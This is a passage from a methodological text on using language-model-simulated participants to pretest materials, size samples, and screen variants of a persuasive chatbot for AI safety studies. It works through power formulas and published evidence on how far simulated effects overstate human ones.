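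Cognitive interviews, which are detailed conversations with respondents, can catch some faults in a study's questions. In *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) write that these interviews are widely recognised as the best way to check how people interpret a question, but that researchers rarely use such a time-consuming method. A team could use simulated participants to find and fix the obvious faults, then interview people about the revised draft.

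### A warning that people don't read

Suppose the forty-chatbot team wants to test a warning label above the chat window that reads "This chatbot may try to change your mind. Check its claims." In the simulated pretest, the software includes this text in all 50 prompts. Several personas' answers express uncertainty about whether "its claims" means everything the chatbot writes or only statistics, so the team clarifies the wording. All 50 personas then pass the manipulation check, and the label seems ready.

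Now suppose that only 30% of real participants read the label, because the rest go straight to the chat. If the warning reduces persuasion by 5 points among those who read it and has no effect on the others, its average effect is

0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.5 points.

A simulator that perfectly predicted how careful readers react would put the effect at 5 points. The traces would not reveal the problem, because every simulated participant had read the label. A cognitive interview might also miss it, because the interviewer would draw the person's attention to the label.

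To find this fault, the team needs to watch people use the chatbot under realistic conditions. It could have 50 people complete the chat without telling them about the label, then ask them what the label said. If 15 remember, the estimated recall rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. Some people may have read the label and forgotten it, but the result would still be a strong reason to move the warning into the conversation or make participants click to dismiss it. The team could also imitate skimming by removing the label from 70% of the simulated participants' prompts, but it could only get that figure by testing the label on people first.

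## Estimating effect sizes and variance for power analysis

Once a team has fixed its materials, it has to decide how many people to recruit. If it recruits too few, it may miss a real harm, and readers may take the null result as reassurance. If it recruits too many, it wastes money and, in a study of manipulation, exposes more people than necessary to a manipulative chatbot. A *power analysis* calculates how many are needed, but it requires an estimate of the effect size before anyone has measured it. Simulated participants are a tempting source for that estimate because they are cheap.

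### Where the sample size comes from

Suppose a team compares one chatbot with a control group and puts n people in each. Let δ be the true difference between the group averages and σ the standard deviation of the outcome. If the team repeated the study many times, the observed difference would vary around δ with a standard deviation, known as the standard error, of

σ√(2/n).

Dividing the observed difference by its standard error gives a test statistic. Its average over many repetitions is d√(n/2), because d = δ/σ, and it varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. At the 5% level, the team declares an effect when the statistic is more than 1.96 from zero. Its chance of detecting a real positive effect is therefore about

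power = Φ(d√(n/2) − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For 80% power, the part in brackets has to equal 0.84. Solving for n gives a slightly more exact version of the earlier 16/d² rule:

n = 2(z for α/2 + z for power)² / d² = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

With a true d of 0.2, the team needs about 393 people per group. If a simulator doubles the effect to 0.4, the formula gives only 98. A study of that size would have Φ(0.2 × √49 − 1.96) = Φ(−0.56), or about 29%, power to detect the true effect. A significant result would also overstate the effect, because with 98 people per group an estimate has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, which is 40% above the true value.

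### Two inputs that can be wrong

A simulator can inflate d, the ratio of the raw effect to the standard deviation, by overstating the effect or understating how much people vary. In the forty-chatbot example, the true effect is 5 points and the standard deviation is 25. The table shows what happens if the team plans its study from a simulator that gets one or both of these values wrong.

| Simulator's error | Effect | Standard deviation | d | People per group | Actual power |
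|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 0.20 | 393 | 80% |
| Standard deviation 30% too small | 5 | 17.5 | 0.29 | 192 | 50% |
| Effect doubled | 10 | 25 | 0.40 | 98 | 29% |
| Both | 10 | 17.5 | 0.57 | 48 | 16% |

A simulator can predict the average effect perfectly and still lead a team to recruit only half the participants it needs. The team would not notice the problem if it compared only the simulated and human averages.

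### What simulated effects imply in practice

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how far such plans would go wrong. They interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, had them complete surveys, economic games and five published experiments, and then simulated every participant. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares five kinds of persona data: demographics, a short self-written description, survey answers, the interview, and the survey and interview together.

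For each experiment, they calculated how many people a researcher aiming for 80% power would recruit, using either the human effect or the simulated one. The numbers below are per condition, except for Cooney et al., where each person experienced both conditions and the number is the total.

| Experiment | d in people | Needed for the human effect | Implied by interview simulations | Implied by survey and interview simulations | Implied by demographic simulations |
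|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames and Fiske | 0.41 | 94 | 20 | 25 | 4 |
| Cooney et al. | 0.37 | 45 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Halevy and Halali | 0.90 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Schilke et al. | 0.33 | 145 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Rai et al. | 0.04 | 10,075 | 4,194 | 4,265 | 311 |

Excluding Rai et al., where people showed no clear effect, the interview simulations implied sample sizes of 3 to 20 participants per condition, but the human effects required 21 to 145. By the power formula above, the Ames and Fiske experiment would have had about 25% power with 20 people per condition, and Schilke et al. would have had about 9% with seven.

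Richer persona data helped, but the simulated effects were still far too large. The median overstatement of d was 8.2 times for demographic simulations, 5.2 for interviews, and 4.9 for surveys and interviews combined. None of the Opus simulations came demonstrably within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect in any experiment. In Rai et al., the demographic simulations also produced a significant effect where people showed none, so a team relying on them could have recruited hundreds of people to look for an effect that may not exist.

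Five experiments are too few to establish a general correction factor, and the researchers chose ones with effects large enough to detect with about 1,000 people. Ashokkumar and colleagues found a roughly twofold overestimate in a much larger set of experiments. Results also depend on the model, and a newer one isn't always better. For Ames and Fiske, interview simulations with the older GPT-4o implied 53 people per condition, much closer to the correct 94 than Opus 5.5's estimate. For Schilke et al., however, the GPT-4o simulations implied only 4.

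### How much of the variation goes missing

Park and colleagues also worked out how much of the inflation in effect sizes came from simulated participants being too alike. Across the four experiments with clear human effects, the smaller spread within conditions accounted for 36% to 38% of the inflation in simulations built from surveys or interviews, and 54% in those built from demographic data. These shares are on a logarithmic scale, so if d was overstated fivefold and the share was 37%, the smaller spread multiplied d by about 1.8 and larger differences between conditions multiplied it by about 2.8.

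One demographic simulation produced an extreme effect size in the Schilke et al. experiment. All 513 simulated participants in one condition chose the target option, but only 1 of 539 did in the other. Because there was almost no variation within either condition, d was 32.

The next table gives the standard deviation of simulated answers as a fraction of the human one. The attitude questions come from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey.

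| Persona data | Attitude questions | Personality questions | Economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Self-written description | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Survey answers | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Interview | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Survey and interview | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| The same people two weeks later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

On attitude questions, the richest personas restored a little over half of the variation that demographic simulations lacked. They did worse on the games, where people made choices about real money. This is a concern for safety studies that measure behaviour, such as whether participants give up part of a bonus. Estimating the standard deviation at 0.55 of its true value would by itself cut the planned sample by 70%.

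Adding more biographical detail may not fix this, because some human variation is unrelated to biography. When people answered the attitude questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer about 80% of the time, while interview simulations did so 96% of the time. A model that gives its best guess for each person leaves out this inconsistency. Conventional statistical models have the same problem, and decision trees trained on other participants' answers reached only 0.85 of the human spread. When Park and colleagues instead asked for the probability of each answer, the probabilities were well calibrated, so a team could probably recover some of the missing spread by drawing answers at random from them. The calibration result covers only attitude questions.

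Variance compression isn't universal. GPT-4o showed little of it in demographic simulations, so a team should measure the spread of responses for its own simulator and outcome.

Training a model on human results can remove most of the inflation. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' surveys, interviews and answers to the same experiments, and the median ratio of simulated to human d fell to 1.0. The ratios for individual experiments still ranged from 0 to 2.0, and in one the model predicted no difference where people showed a clear one. More importantly, the method requires results from the experiment the team is trying to plan.

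### Small human pilots mislead too

A team could instead estimate the effect from a small pilot with people. With 50 people in each group and a true d of 0.2, the standard error of the estimate is about √(2/50) = 0.2, as large as the effect itself. About one pilot in six will give an estimate of 0.4 or more, and the team will plan a study with at most 98 people per group. Another one in six will give an estimate of zero or less, and the team may abandon a real effect.

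Proceeding only after a significant pilot makes the problem worse. The estimate must reach about 0.39 to be significant, so every significant positive pilot overstates the effect by a factor of nearly two or more. A main study sized from that estimate will have at most 30% power.

A human pilot gives a much better estimate of the standard deviation than of the effect size. If those 100 people have a standard deviation of 25 points within their groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 29, assuming roughly normal data. For an effect of 5 points, that means recruiting between 300 and 530 people per group, which is a wide but usable range. The same pilot's 95% interval for d would typically run from about −0.2 to 0.6, which is too wide to be much help in choosing a sample size.

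A larger pilot reduces a human pilot's errors because they are random, but running a simulator more times does not reduce its errors.

### When experts guess

Researchers often rely on expert judgement when they have no data, and this can fail badly as well. For their trial of novices in a biology laboratory, Hong and colleagues assumed a success rate for each of three core tasks:

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with language models |
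|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% |

Allowing for some correlation between tasks, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with language models to complete all three. This implied about 75 people per group for 90% power in a one-sided test. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the language model group completed all three, nine people in total. The assumption about cell culture was close for the internet group, where 55.3% succeeded, but the other two tasks were far harder than the team had expected.

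In a companion forecasting study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) also predicted the rates, giving 12% and 27%. These forecasts were less optimistic but still well above the actual rates. By the usual approximation, the trial would have needed about 115 people per group to detect a difference between 12% and 27%.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the success rate determines the variance, so a wrong estimate of the control group's rate can leave a trial underpowered even if the assumed benefit is right. The planned rates imply that the odds of success would be about 2.9 times as high with language models, an odds ratio of 2.9. Using the success rate observed in the internet group, Hong and colleagues calculated a power of about 73% for an odds ratio of 3 and 36% for an odds ratio of 2. So even if the models had helped about as much as planned in relative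 terms, the trial's power would have been well below 90%. Restoring 90% power would have taken roughly 150 people per group, twice as many as the team recruited.

This limits what policymakers can conclude from the null result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main outcome alone could not rule out that the models more than doubled novices' chances of success.

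### How two persuasion studies set their size

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid human persuaders in an online quiz. The researchers ran a 35-person pilot to test the software and estimate how often people answered correctly, but not to estimate the effect of persuasion. They assumed that a model would raise agreement with the persuader by 10 percentage points and a human by 5, then simulated the experiment 1,000 times with ordinary statistical software. These assumptions gave a d of about 0.27.

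The observed difference between Claude and the human persuaders was 7.6 points (a d of about 0.38), larger than the assumed 5. Underestimating the difference is safer than overestimating it. With 697 people in the two persuasion groups, the study would have had about 95% power even if the true difference had been only 5 points.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive. They started from the smallest effect they cared about, a 25% reduction in persuasion. In their pilot, ChatGPT had moved people by 0.91 points on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.43, so a 25% reduction would be about 0.23 points, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. They acknowledged having no scientific justification for choosing 25%, but reasoned that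 ChatGPT would still be very persuasive after a reduction of that size.

Detecting a d of 0.15 with 90% power takes about 930 people per group. DiGiuseppe and Robison planned for 500 because they expected to explain half of the variation in final ratings from what they already knew about participants, such as their first rating. If such information explains a share R² of the variance, the required sample shrinks to

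n × (1 − R²).

The study's final model explained only 15.6% of the variance. One likely reason is that the study included only people who already agreed with a misconception, so their first ratings didn't vary much. At that R², the study needed nearly 800 people per group. With 2,144 participants in four groups, it had about 76% power to detect the planned effect. It still succeeded because the stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (d = 0.22), a larger effect than planned.

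A simulated pilot would probably have made this mistake worse. In simulations by Park and colleagues, correlations between attitude questions were 1.5 to 2.8 times as strong as in people. If the same holds for first and final ratings, the simulated R² will be too high and the planned sample too small.

### Why more simulated participants don't help

Since simulated responses cost almost nothing, a team might hope to make up for their flaws by generating many of them. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a study of 100 people has 52% power and one with 1,000 simulated responses has more than 99.9%. The calculation uses a formula for a single group, and with two groups of 100 people each, the power would be only 29%.

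The larger problem is bias. The squared error of a simulated effect has two parts on average:

squared error = bias² + sampling variance.

Only the second part shrinks as the team adds simulated participants. The simulator from the earlier table estimates a 5-point effect as 10 points, with a standard deviation of 17.5. With 100 simulated participants per group, its 95% confidence interval is about 5.1 to 14.9. With 10,000 per group, the interval narrows to 9.5 to 10.5 but is still centered on 10 points instead of 5. At that size, if the simulator wrongly gave a 1-point effect to a version that has no effect on people, the result would be statistically significant about 98% of the time. Yang's theorem includes a similar limit, a bias that remains even if the model has unlimited training data.

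Yang does propose a correction. Let N be the number of people per group in an ordinary human study, λ the variance of simulated responses divided by the human variance, b the simulator's average bias, and Δ the smallest effect of interest. Leaving out a term for prompts whose condition is unclear, the number of simulated responses per group is

N × λ / (1 − |b|/Δ)².

The formula has a serious flaw, because b is an average over conditions and errors in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier example, errors of −2 points for version 12 and +3 for the control group hid the whole effect, but the average bias is only 0.5. With N = 393 and λ = 1, the formula gives 485 simulated responses per group, although no number of responses could reveal the effect. Conversely, a simulator that is 6 points too high in both groups gets the effect exactly right, yet the team has to abandon it because the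 bias exceeds Δ. The formula also gives a smaller sample when λ is below 1, so a simulator with compressed variance appears to need fewer responses.

Yang recommends two checks that could catch such errors: plotting the bias for each condition, then testing whether the simulated and human effects agree. But the main protocol uses all N people per group for the final test. In a worked example, Yang claims a 75% saving, from $16,000 to about $4,000, but counts only the 500 people used for calibration. Running the full human study as well would raise the total cost to about $20,000. A later version of the protocol lets the team use part of the calibration sample for the test instead. The calibration sample is only a quarter the size of the full human study, so it is much less able to show whether the effects agree.

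Yang's formula can't determine how many participants a human study needs, because it takes that number, N, as an input. Yang also excludes safety-critical applications and experiments unlike anything in the model's training data. These exclusions probably cover many studies of new AI systems.

### Shrinking a simulated effect

If a team has human results from several similar experiments, it can measure how much its simulator overstates effects and divide new estimates by that factor. We can roughly test this on the results from Park and colleagues by dividing the interview simulation's d for each of the four experiments with clear effects by the median overstatement in the other three.

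| Experiment | Simulated d | Corrected d | d in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halevy and Halali | 4.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Schilke et al. | 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ames and Fiske | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Cooney et al. | 2.84 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The correction works almost perfectly for two experiments and poorly for the others. For Ames and Fiske, the team would recruit about 500 people per condition when 94 were enough. For Cooney et al., the corrected effect is still too large, and a study planned on it would have about 48% power. Correcting by the largest overstatement from the other experiments would still have left the effect too large, since Cooney et al. had the largest overstatement of all.

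Shrinking the raw estimate is clearly better than using it as is, but the result is too uncertain to set a sample size by itself. A team could use the result to check whether an effect they hope to detect is at all plausible.

### Planning on the smallest effect that matters

The safest approach is to calculate the sample size without the simulator's effect estimate. The forty-chatbot team could decide that a shift of less than 5 points would not change what anyone does about the chatbot, then plan for an effect of 5 points, using the standard deviation from a human pilot. The study will have more power than planned if the true effect is larger, and the team may miss a smaller effect, which it has already judged to matter less.

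The choice of threshold needs justification, because a shift of 2 points could matter a great deal if the chatbot has a hundred million users, but detecting it would take more than six times as many people. After the first couple of hundred participants, the team can check the overall standard deviation without comparing the groups, and recruit more people if participants vary more than the pilot suggested.

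### Testing the analysis plan

The team can also run its complete analysis code on simulated data before recruiting anyone, to test whether the planned analysis works. This may reveal, for example, that the code drops participants who left the chat early.

To test power as well, the team should set the important quantities itself. It can widen the spread of the simulated answers to match the human pilot, remove the simulator's own treatment effect, and add an effect of exactly 5 points. It can then count how often the analysis detects that effect across many samples. With no effect added, the analysis should still detect one in about 5% of samples. Repeating this with different values of R² would show how much the plan depends on the first rating.

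In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues originally registered a statistical test that is unreliable when very few people succeed, and they replaced it before learning which group each participant was in. If they had tried the original plan on simulated data with success rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, they would probably have discovered before the trial began that both the test and the sample size depended on novices doing fairly well.

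## Ranking conditions and choosing which to run with people

Testing all forty versions of the chatbot would take 16,400 people, and a better power analysis won't make that affordable. A team with a budget for 4,400 people can properly test only ten, so it has to choose which ones. Researchers usually choose by judgement, but with simulated participants they can use a stated procedure instead.

### The screening algorithm

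1. Write out every condition and the control as prompts, with several paraphrases of each.
2. Run the same simulated participants through all of them, under more than one configuration of the simulator.
3. Estimate each condition's simulated effect against the control.
4. Apply a rule, chosen in advance, to decide which conditions to keep.
5. Run the surviving conditions and the control with people, and draw conclusions only from the human data.

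If a team tests forty versions on people and reports the ten best, luck will have helped some of the ten, and their effects will look too large. Choosing the ten from simulated data avoids this bias in the human estimates, because the choice doesn't depend on the human results.

For the fourth step, a team can keep every version whose simulated effect is statistically significant, every version whose effect exceeds some size, or the k versions with the largest effects. These rules respond very differently to a simulator that exaggerates. A simple model of the simulator shows why:

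simulated effect = b × human effect + e

Here b is the inflation that all versions share, and e is the error specific to each version. In the table, b is 2 and e differs between versions. The significance column assumes 1,000 simulated participants per group and a simulated standard deviation of 17.5 points, so any effect above about 1.5 points is significant.

| Version | Effect in people | Simulated effect | Significant | At least 5 points | At least 10 points | Top three |
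|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 12 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | keep | keep | drop | drop |
| 19 | 3 | 8 | keep | keep | drop | keep |
| 24 | 1 | 7 | keep | keep | drop | keep |
| 31 | 0 | 3 | keep | drop | drop | drop |
| 38 | 0 | −1 | drop | drop | drop | drop |

Statistical significance in the simulation is a poor rule for choosing which conditions to run with people. With enough simulated participants, even a tiny spurious effect becomes significant, so a team with a large computing budget would keep nearly every condition, including those with no real effect.

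A threshold on effect size doesn't have this problem, but inflation changes the human effect it corresponds to. With b = 2, a threshold of 5 simulated points lets through versions that move people by only 2.5. The team could double the threshold to compensate, but then any version whose effect the simulator underestimates, like version 7, would fall below it. The right correction is also hard to know, because inflation varied a great deal across the experiments that Park and colleagues simulated.

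The value of b doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling every effect leaves the order unchanged. But e can still change the order, which is why version 7 loses its place to two weaker versions. Ranking also keeps exactly k versions, whether none of the versions work or all of them do. That isn't a good reason to select by significance instead, because the budget usually fixes k anyway.

### How well simulated effects match human ones

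The largest test so far appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents along with the experimental messages and survey questions, asked how those people would respond, and compared the answers across conditions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, their earlier working paper on nearly the same archive, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. Open-weight models also did well.

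GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. Bickley, an economist at QUT, concludes that a model may correctly predict which of two messages will work better but still be unreliable about how much better. A team can tolerate this error if it only needs to rank its conditions.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also assembled 15 *megastudies*, large experiments that each test many interventions side by side. These contained 606 effects, about 40 per study, which makes them much closer to the forty-chatbot problem than the main archive, which has about seven per study. The correlations were lower in the megastudies, but GPT-4 still predicted the effects about as well as pooled expert forecasters did, so the experts evidently found these effects harder to predict too.

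The *Nature* paper used its archives to assess language models for pilot testing and intervention selection, and concluded that they can augment experiments. It also examined whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine, a misuse that closely resembles a safety team's screen. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such messages but still be able to pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. A ranked list of manipulative chatbots could help a manipulator in the same way, so a team should think carefully before publishing one.

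### Significant effects where people showed none

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) tested the significance rule more directly, though they didn't set out to. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, they repeated 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the human participants, and counted an effect as replicated if it was significant and in the original direction. GPT-4 replicated 76.0% of 618 main effects. However, where the original studies had found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time.

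Suppose those rates held for the forty versions of the chatbot, ten of which work. A team that kept every version with a significant effect in the simulation would keep about eight of the ten, along with 21 or 22 of the thirty that do nothing. About 26% of the versions kept would work, compared with 25% of the original forty, so the screen would have done little better than dropping eleven versions at random. This calculation is rough because some of the human null results were probably real effects that the original studies were too small to detect, and versions of one chatbot may behave differently from separate experiments.

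Newer models did not remove the problem. A 2025 revision covered 156 experiments and three models (listed by Tsinghua University as ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3). The models replicated 73% to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for 68% to 83% of the effects that were null in humans. Simulated effects were two to three times as large as the originals.

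The models did worse on *interaction effects*, where the effect of one treatment depends on another factor. In the revision, they replicated 46% to 63% of these. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which re-ran published experiments on media effects, found a similar gap, replicating 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. The paper notes that interactions also replicate less often in people, partly because detecting them takes larger samples, so some of the failures may be due to the original findings.

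Safety researchers often care about interactions, such as whether a warning works better against emotional appeals than against misleading statistics. The evidence gives little reason to trust a simulator's ranking of warnings on that question. Ranking warnings by how much each reduces persuasion by a single chatbot is simpler, because it requires only main effects.

### Predicting results without simulating anyone

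Researchers can also ask a model to predict an experiment's result without using personas. *The AI interviewer* reports that Chen and colleagues did this for 276 field experiments in economics, with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* gives the number of experiments as 319, and adds that GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes and did worse on studies of gender or non-Western settings. Choosing the right outcome helps a team decide whether an idea is worth testing, but it doesn't help much when forty chatbots all have effects in the same direction and the team needs to know which effect is largest.

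The same limit applies to a result from Manning and colleagues, in which a model predicted the correct sign for 10 of 12 effects. The participants in those experiments were also language models, so the result is only weak evidence about people.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides stronger evidence because the models had to forecast the size of each effect. They read the preregistrations of 39 studies and forecast 889 treatment effects. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and the forecasts were substantially better than assuming no effect or the average effect of the other papers.

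On the chatbot example's scale, where a standard deviation is 25 points, that median error is only 1.4 points. The mean squared error was 0.0218, which gives a root mean squared error of √0.0218 × 25, or 3.7 points. This is larger than the median because it gives more weight to large misses, and a few forecasts were far off even though most were close. Errors of that size could easily reverse the order of a version that moves people by 5 points and one that does nothing.

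### Why a high correlation can hide a weak ranking

An archive of experiments contains effects of very different sizes, so a simulator can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing treatments that change many minds from those that change almost none. Conditions within a single study are often variations on one idea, so their effects differ much less and errors of the same size distort the ranking more.

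Suppose that average effects differ between studies with a standard deviation of 6 points. Within each study, effects differ with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which is the spread among forty chatbots if ten work by 5 points and the rest do nothing. After correction for inflation, the simulator misses each effect by a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. Its correlation with the true effects is then

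across all studies: √[(6² + 2.2²) / (6² + 2.2² + 4²)] ≈ 0.85

within one study: √[2.2² / (2.2² + 4²)] ≈ 0.48

A simulator could therefore match the headline figure from the working paper and still rank the forty chatbots only moderately well. Its top ten would include five or six of the ten versions that work, compared with two or three in a random ten.

These inputs are invented, and the real within-study figure could be better or worse. If a simulator exaggerates the effects of all vaccine messages equally, for example, their order doesn't change. Noise in the human data also makes simulators look worse than they are. In this example, with 400 people per group, even a perfect simulator's predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.87 with the measured effects because of chance.

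A model can be highly accurate within one study. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, and GPT-3.5's at 0.07. This gap shows how much the choice of simulator matters, but one good result doesn't establish how GPT-4 would do on forty similar scripts.

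Model size also affects how well simulations replicate human results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model replicated three of the nine, and the 72-billion-parameter version replicated seven. Even the strongest models failed on some experiments. The paper attributes much of the success to instruction tuning, which is a problem for teams that want to use base models to get a wider range of answers. They may have to choose between a simulator that gets the direction of effects right and one whose participants vary as much as people do.

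Simulators detect large differences more easily than small ones, so ranking broad strategies first may help. The forty chatbots might include eight that tell emotional stories, eight that cite statistics, and so on. The team could use the simulator to compare these groups, then test several scripts from each promising group with people instead of trusting the simulator's exact ranking of scripts. This works only if the differences between strategies are larger than the differences between scripts that use the same strategy.

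### The case for cheap, imperfect rankings

A coarse ranking can still be valuable because it is easy to extend. A team that can simulate forty chatbots can probably simulate 400. Suppose the chatbots' effects follow a bell curve with an average of 1.25 points and a standard deviation of 2.2, and the simulator's within-study correlation is 0.48. The ten chatbots that the simulator ranks highest out of forty would then move people by about 2.5 points on average, compared with about 3.7 for the top ten of 400. This gain depends on the extra 360 chatbots being as good and as varied as the first forty, which is hard to achieve by writing variations on the same script. Still, simulating more chatbots helps a team search for the most persuasive one that a bad actor might build.

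The team also has to compare the screen with how it would otherwise choose conditions. If two researchers would otherwise pick ten versions after a short discussion, a simulator that forecasts as well as a pool of experts is an improvement. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed forecasts for 100 projects and found that people overestimate treatment effects on average, that expertise in a field does not make them more accurate, and that more confident forecasters are less accurate. The average forecast was still quite predictive.

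A team doesn't have to choose between the two. Bickley reports that in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, combining model predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Averaging helps because people and models make partly different mistakes. If each has an error of 4 points and the errors correlate at 0.3, the error of the average is

4 × √[(1 + 0.3) / 2] ≈ 3.2 points,

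which would raise the within-study correlation in the example from 0.48 to about 0.56. Since the simulator inflates effects, the team should put both sets of forecasts on a common scale before averaging them, or the simulator's larger numbers will dominate.

### Memorised results and unfamiliar experiments

Models may predict the results of published experiments accurately partly because they have memorised them. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in econometrics, argues that the important test is whether a model can simulate behaviour in entirely new designs.

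The best studies checked whether models could be recalling the results they were asked to predict. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, and the *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies that were not public before the model's cut-off date. Vivalt used only studies whose results first appeared in 2026, and models with earlier cut-offs. Recall of specific results therefore can't explain most of this accuracy. Cui and colleagues used published experiments, which the model could have recalled, but recall should have reproduced the null results, and the model turned most of them into significant effects.

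These checks don't establish how well a simulator will predict the results of a kind of experiment that nobody has run. An unpublished survey experiment can still resemble hundreds of published ones. The main archive consists of US surveys whose treatments were mostly text that people read once. A ten-minute argument with a chatbot already differs from that, and weeks of companionship with one differ much more. Bickley adds that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, so a screen could favour messages that work on those groups.

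Screening requires only prediction, so a simulator could put forty chatbots in a useful order even if all its participants were implausible. Researchers can check the order by comparing it with human results from the same kind of study. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) sees no good reason to believe that "digital twins" are accurate simulations of people, and complains that models make everyone in a demographic category respond alike. But he considers language models excellent at prediction, which he distinguishes from measuring what a public thinks. Hewitt also calls for validation in a Stanford University article (2025), warning that simulations could do harm if researchers use them in place of human experiments or in ways that nobody has properly validated.

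## How screening discards effects that are real in humans

Any screen that saves participants will sometimes drop a version that works. How often this happens depends on how accurate the simulator is, how strict the screen is, and how many of the versions work. The forty-chatbot team can estimate the loss with two simple models.

### A pass/fail screen

The simpler model treats a screen like a medical test. Each version either affects people or doesn't, and the screen either keeps it or drops it. *Sensitivity* is the share of effective versions that the screen keeps, and *specificity* is the share of ineffective versions that it drops.

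Suppose that eight of the forty versions work. Nobody has measured a screen's sensitivity and specificity for persuasive chatbots, so for illustration we use the most extreme rates reported in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024). At best, the simulations reproduced 81% of main effects, which gives a sensitivity of 0.81. At worst, they produced significant results in 83% of the cases where people showed none, which gives a specificity of 0.17.

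This screen would keep about 6.5 of the eight working versions and 26.6 of the 32 useless ones, or about 33 in total. It would drop about seven versions, including about 1.5 that work. At 400 people per version, the team would avoid recruiting about 2,800 of its 16,400 participants.

Dropping seven versions at random would have saved as many participants and lost only 1.4 working versions on average. A screen does better than chance only if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.98.

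The next table keeps the sensitivity at 0.81 and varies the specificity.

| Specificity | Versions kept | Versions dropped | Working versions dropped | Participants saved | Share of kept versions that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 33 | 7 | 1.5 | 2,800 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 22 | 18 | 1.5 | 7,000 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 13 | 27 | 1.5 | 10,800 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 32 | 1.5 | 12,800 | 80% |

The team loses 1.5 working versions in every row, because this loss depends only on the sensitivity. But it saves more than four times as many participants at a specificity of 0.95 as at 0.17. A simulator that finds effects almost everywhere is therefore a poor screening tool, since it saves few participants and still discards some real effects.

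With any given simulator, a stricter threshold raises specificity by dropping more useless versions, but it also drops more working ones. The pass/fail model counts all working versions equally, although a team would much rather lose a weak one than a strong one.

### A screen that ranks

A more realistic model gives each version a true effect and a simulated effect, and assumes that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Let t be a version's true effect, measured in standard deviations above the average version. Its simulated effect, on the same kind of scale, will average r × t and vary around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If the team keeps every version whose simulated effect is above a cut-off c, the chance that this one survives is

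Φ((r × t − c) / √(1 − r²)).

The team sets c at 0.674 to keep the top quarter. A version two standard deviations above average then has a 97% chance of passing the screen if r is 0.85, 65% if r is 0.5, and 39% if r is 0.2. With a useless simulator, the chance would be 25%.

If the chatbots' effects average 1.25 points with a standard deviation of 2.2, as in the earlier example, a chatbot two standard deviations above the average moves people by about 5.7 points. About one in forty chatbots would be that persuasive, and it is the one a safety team most needs to find. A correlation of 0.85 between simulated and human effects across many studies could correspond to a correlation of only 0.48 among the chatbots within a single study. With a correlation of 0.48, the chance that screening keeps the most persuasive chatbot falls to 63%.

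The chance also depends heavily on how many versions the team can afford to keep:

| Correlation | Keep the top half | Keep the top quarter | Keep the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 99.9% | 97% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 65% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 39% | 18% |

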